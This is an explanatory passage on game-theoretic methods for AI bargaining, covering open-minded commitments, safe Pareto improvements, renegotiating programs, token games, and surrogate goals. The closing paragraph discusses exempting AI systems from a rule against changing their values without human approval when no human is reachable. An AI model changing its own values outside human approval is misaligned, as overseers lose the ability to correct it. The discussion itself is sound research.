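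In Dai's coin toss, a predictor asks for 100 dollars on heads, and on tails pays 10,000 to agents that would have paid on heads. Suppose an agent has committed to paying, the coin lands heads, and the agent then realises for the first time that the predictor might be perverse and reward only agents that would refuse. An ordinary updateless agent keeps to the policy it chose from its original beliefs, and pays. The open-minded agent also ignores the fact that the coin landed heads, but it asks what probability q it should have given to a perverse predictor. Before the toss, a policy of paying would have gained it 4,950 − 5,000q on average, and a policy of refusing 5,000q. So it pays if q is below 49.5% and otherwise refuses.

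The same method could help the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's war. Suppose one had committed to punishing demands for more than the Nash solution gives, before it knew of any alternative. It could reconsider on learning of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it wouldn't have to reconsider merely because it had met an opponent who wanted more.

One objection was that an agent could achieve this by reserving some probability from the start for possibilities it hadn't thought of. A defender of the idea agreed that this might prevent some bad commitments. But the agent would still have to decide what to do when it thought of one of those possibilities, and whether to judge it using its old beliefs or the ones it should have had.

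Soto cautioned that open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off between responding to information and resisting manipulation. It helps an agent find partial commitments that look beneficial given what people currently know about game theory, and that knowledge could be wrong. A defender replied that if the agent knows of a specific reason why open-mindedness would hurt it, such as opponents who punish agents for revising their policies, the open-minded method can itself recommend that the agent stop revising. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that revising will do more harm than good.

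## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the cost of failed bargaining

None of the proposals in the previous section reliably stops two players from committing to incompatible demands. Another approach leaves the demands unchanged but changes what happens when they clash. Players can agree to this even if they disagree about what is fair and who would win.

### The desert dispute

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have just found oil. Each country either demands the desert or refrains, and either raises an army or doesn't. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. A country with an army can invade one without. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's comes first.

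| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country leaves the decision to a commission, led by Alice in one and Bob in the other, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions will raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, where war is possible. The countries may be unable to agree on a peaceful outcome beforehand. If each thinks its own commission will win the desert, each expects a payoff of 2, but no peaceful outcome gives the two countries more than 2 in total.

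They can still agree to change the game. Both tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it cost 3, perhaps by paying them according to this table:

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without them, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome gives the countries the same payoffs as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because each country can know that it won't lose by the change without estimating how likely war was.

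The pretended loss of 3 is essential. If the commissions used the real payoffs, demanding without an army would always be better than refraining, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have got 2 would be worse off.

The argument needs two assumptions about the commissions:

- They never take a dominated action, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play the rest of the game.
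- They play games of the same form alike. Two games have the same form if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions fairly weak, but each can fail. A commission that can make further commitments, or that expects to play again, may have reason to play a dominated action. Under the second assumption, the names of the actions don't matter, but people often coordinate on an option because its name or setting makes it stand out. A commission might also make bolder demands when it is sending a politician than when it is sending troops, even if its pay is the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include such context, but then the two games may no longer have the same form.

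Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, since an unarmed country that faces an army gets −5. In a program game, both countries can submit a program that plays the replacement game if the other program is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. The best reply to an armed demand earns 0, so a country that expects at least 0 from the original game can't gain by submitting a different program. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can arise in a program equilibrium in this way if the original game gives every player at least its threat point.

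### When only one side changes

Sometimes one player can make the improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects, and the robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. The players also disagree about which project the robots should choose.

Suppose player 1 makes its robot unable to steal, and has it value the four combinations of projects as it would have done in the original conflict. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots still compete over the projects, presumably with the same result as before, but both players gain whatever that result is:

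| Projects chosen | With theft and guarding | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Both on project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Robot 1 on project 1, robot 2 on project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Robot 1 on project 2, robot 2 on project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both on project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

A player with this power could instead commit its robot to project 2 without theft and earn 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other player may resist an obvious attempt at coercion, out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation, but has no reason to resist a change that helps it.

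Surrogate goals apply the idea to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes an agent that builds its successor to care about some otherwise unimportant outcome as well as its real goal. The successor gives in to threats against the new goal as often as it would to equally credible threats against the real one. If the threatener loses less by carrying out the new threats, it will prefer them, and carrying one out doesn't harm the agent's real goal.

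### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players can't put probabilities on what their representatives will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), each player instead has probabilistic beliefs, which may be wrong, about the programs it might meet, and submits whichever program does best on average given those beliefs.

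These players can read each other's code and still fail to agree. In one example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Each player may think that the other will probably submit a program that asks for its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists. The best reply to such a program is to insist, so both players insist and they never meet.

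A renegotiating program adds a second stage to whatever program the player would have submitted, which is its default:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, play the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

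After a clash, the assistants could both propose slot 3, which would give each player a payoff of 1. Two parties about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

A player might refuse to add this stage for fear of looking weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each player is certain others won't punish renegotiation, meaning that if two programs don't end up renegotiating, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the other's default. Adding the stage then can't leave either player worse off, because the programs either agree on an outcome at least as good for both or do what they would have done anyway.

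### A floor under failed bargaining

Renegotiation seems to bring the original problem back, because the players may propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list many outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for everyone.

In a version of Slepnev's number-naming game where players can demand only whole numbers from 1 to 9, the efficient outcomes are the splits that add up to 10, so the least either player can get from an efficient outcome is 1. If both players demand 9, both get nothing by default. The first player's program lists every outcome that gives the second player exactly 1 and the first player anything from 1 to 9. The second player's program does the same with the roles reversed. The lists share only (1,1), so each player gets 1 instead of 0.

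The first player risks little by offering this. An opponent facing a demand of 9 could already get 1 by giving in, so the offer gives it no reason to hold out. If the first player offered 3 instead, the opponent would do better to hold out against a demand of 9 than to accept 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version. Players always weakly prefer programs that make this minimal offer, and if all of them use such programs, each gets at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. The theorem has two main conditions on beliefs. Programs that never renegotiate must treat a renegotiating program like its default, as before. And if a player adds only minimal offers to its list, the others may accept some of the new offers but must not remove anything from their own lists.

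A program must also be able to make its list depend on the opponent's list. Otherwise, a player who added (1,1) to deal with stubborn opponents might get (1,1) even against an opponent who would have agreed to something better.

No higher floor holds in general. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that whenever the players' interests partly conflict, there are beliefs under which they do no better than this floor, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. How much the floor helps depends on the game. In the Chicken example from the previous section, it is −1, the payoff for swerving alone, compared with −100 for a crash. But in Slepnev's original game, where players can also write 0 and 10, one efficient split is 10–0, so the floor is 0 and the guarantee adds nothing.

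The published algorithm also has a flaw, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, acknowledges. The algorithm makes the minimal offer to any program of the right type, however aggressively that program renegotiates, so an opponent risks little by asking for more at the second stage. Making the offer conditional looks like a straightforward fix, but the Center has not yet confirmed that it works.

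### Commitments that others can check

The desert agreement relies on each country knowing how the other's commission values the outcomes. That is hard to check, and perhaps impossible if the people deciding have something at stake themselves. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for improvements that rely only on promises whose breach an observer could detect afterwards.

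Their main device is a token game, which has no consequences of its own. The players first promise what they will really do after each possible result. They then play the token game, for example by each writing a move on paper and turning the papers over together.

Their example is a dispute over a newly navigable seaway. Each country claims either the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by announcement or with its navy. Whatever the other country does, announcing a partial claim is better than making a full claim of either kind, so by default both make partial claims. The game is then a form of Chicken. If each country expects to win and get a payoff of about 5, they can't agree on any single outcome, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total.

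They can agree on a token game that turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

| Token result | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Let one country, chosen at random, claim everything with its navy 80% of the time; otherwise both announce partial claims |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Let the first claim everything with its navy two-thirds of the time, and the second a third of the time |
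| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Toss a coin between a real clash and two partial announcements |

When one country claims everything with its navy, the other claims everything by announcement, which gives them 8 and −1. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4.) The new game has the same form as the old one and is at least as good for both countries in every case. Public random numbers let anyone check that the countries kept their word.

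In this example, a clash is still half as violent as in the original game. If the countries removed the violence completely and changed nothing else, the game would no longer have the same form, and they would have a reason to send their navies more often.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises not to take certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. A computer can decide the question quickly for token games with lotteries. A third kind of commitment, which suits programs better than people, is possible if all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then promise to replace any wasteful result with a better one, and a safe improvement exists whenever a wasteful result is possible.

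### Burning, paying and betting

Token games can't help Aliceland and Bobbesia. The payoffs in each of their peaceful outcomes already total 2, the most available, so those payoffs have to stay fixed, and changing only the payoffs for war would change the form of the game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) ask how much more players could achieve with three further powers.

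The least obvious method is burning utility, which means throwing away some of one's own payoff. It helps when the only available way to improve a result for one player would also raise the other's payoff and so change the game's structure. The other player can restore that structure by destroying its extra gain. In two-player games where a plain token game offers no improvement, burning can benefit only one player.

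Transfers between players help more often. In an uneven version of Chicken, the drivers get −9 each in a crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only the second driver swerves, the first gets 6 and the second gets 1. If only the first swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 5. The first driver's win gives the highest total in the game, 7. After any other result, the drivers can carry out that winning outcome more often and share the proceeds. The first driver's payoffs of −9, 1, 3 and 6 then become −6, 2, 3.6 and 6, while the second driver's payoffs don't change. No token game with payments does better here. A crash still leaves the drivers with a combined loss of 15, down from 18.

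The players can sell an outsider the right to any surplus they can't keep themselves. They promise to carry out the outcome with the highest total payoff whatever the token result, to make payments that leave each player with its original payoff from that result, and to give the surplus to whoever holds a certain contract. They sell the contract beforehand and split the price.

In the desert dispute, the contract pays the buyer 8 after a token war, because the countries then share 2 instead of losing a total of 6. If a buyer expects each commission to demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, a token war has a probability of 1/16 and the contract is worth 0.5. Each country gets 0.25 in advance, which raises its average payoff from 0.75 to 1. After a token war, each country gets 1 from sharing the desert and pays the buyer 4. Apart from its share of the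 price, it is left with −3, the same as after a real war, but without any fighting.

The scheme works for almost any game that isn't purely competitive, provided the players make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise, they could raise the price by making bad results more likely. The buyer must also have no influence on play, and the price must stay hidden until play ends. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that players can transfer utility without loss or limit, which is a strong assumption for countries or rival AI systems.

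To see how often safe Pareto improvements exist, they generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

| Commitments available | Games with a safe improvement | Games where each player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
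| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Most of the increase from payments comes from games in which only one player can gain. The other player loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason of its own to agree. Payments also let the players divide the gain in more ways, which gives them more to argue about. With payments, the players' favourite improvements differ in 8.4% of all the games, compared with 0.2% when the players can only give representatives different goals.

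These percentages are weak evidence about real disputes, whose payoffs aren't random. Payments can't improve the desert dispute or symmetric Chicken, because every outcome except the disaster has the same total payoff. But giving the commissions different goals removes the war from the desert dispute entirely. The experiment didn't include the contract with an outsider.

### Do players demand more when failure costs less?

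Each of these schemes keeps the demands fixed by making the players or their representatives face a game of the same form. But whoever chooses the demands may know that failed bargaining now does less harm.

In the game with demands from 1 to 9, suppose a player thinks its opponent will write 5 with probability 47% and 1 with probability 53%. Writing 5 earns 5 for certain. Without renegotiation, a clash gives each player 0, so writing 9 earns 9 × 0.53 = 4.77 on average and the player writes 5. If renegotiation raises the result of a clash to 1, writing 9 earns 5.24 on average, so the player writes 9. An opponent who writes 5 then gets 1 instead of the 5 it would have got without renegotiation.

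The opponent still does better by taking part, since refusing would earn it 0. So everyone can have a reason to use the fallback even though its existence has made someone worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares programs given the players' beliefs, not worlds with and without renegotiation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that a player might set before it takes part. Participation independence means that the other side makes the same demands as it would have if this player had declined. The player who wrote 9 satisfies this condition because it chose its number without knowing whether the opponent would take part. Foreknowledge independence means that the other side makes the same demands as it would have if it had known beforehand that this player would decline. The player who wrote 9 fails this condition because,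 with that knowledge, it would have written 5. If it meets an opponent who writes 5 and doesn't renegotiate, both get nothing instead of 5 each. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary, and the Center says the argument for it is less clear.

Oesterheld has raised a different doubt, which is that the original argument shows only that a safe improvement beats the default it starts from. Players could also choose something unrelated to that default, which might be better. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting any program serve as the default.

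### What each side has to verify

The desert agreement requires each country to check the other commission's instructions and how it values the outcomes. Renegotiating programs require more, since each player has to know what the other would have demanded from an opponent that didn't renegotiate. Otherwise, a player can't tell whether the other side raised its demands because the fallback was available. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals might require less, because others may only have to confirm that the agent's goal has changed and that the agent fully controls the bargaining.

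Besides enforcement, a token game needs only public acts and public random numbers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest enforcing the outcome through courts or the threat of a lost reputation, but both may be too weak when the stakes are high. In the desert dispute, a country that has lost the unarmed contest could gain 5 by raising an army against a neighbour that kept its promise.

### Does it stop the race to commit?

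A safe Pareto improvement does not change the reward for committing first. A driver who throws out the steering wheel in time still gets 5 from an opponent who sees it and swerves. If both drivers throw out their wheels and neither sees the other do it, a payoff floor of −1 means they lose 1 each instead of 100.

That holds only if they decide whether to throw out the wheel as though a crash still cost 100. In the previous section, throwing it out was worthwhile only if the other driver was less than about 3% likely to have done so already. If a crash costs 1, the comparison becomes

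5(1 − q) − q > 2(1 − q) − q,

which is true whenever q is below 1. Each driver then gains by committing however likely the other is to have done the same. Both commit and get −1, when they could have averaged 2 by tossing a coin. The floor has made losing much cheaper and the race more attractive, and the drivers end up worse off than careful ones would have been without it.

The timing of commitments creates another difficulty. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players commit independently, without seeing each other's choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but it hasn't checked this precisely. An agent that has committed to a demand without allowing for renegotiation can't add that option later, and surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.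 Otherwise, the agent choosing the demands would have nothing to lose from the diverted threats.

Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. The Center's example is a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misbehaviour. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human, but the exception would have to be hard for a misaligned system to abuse.
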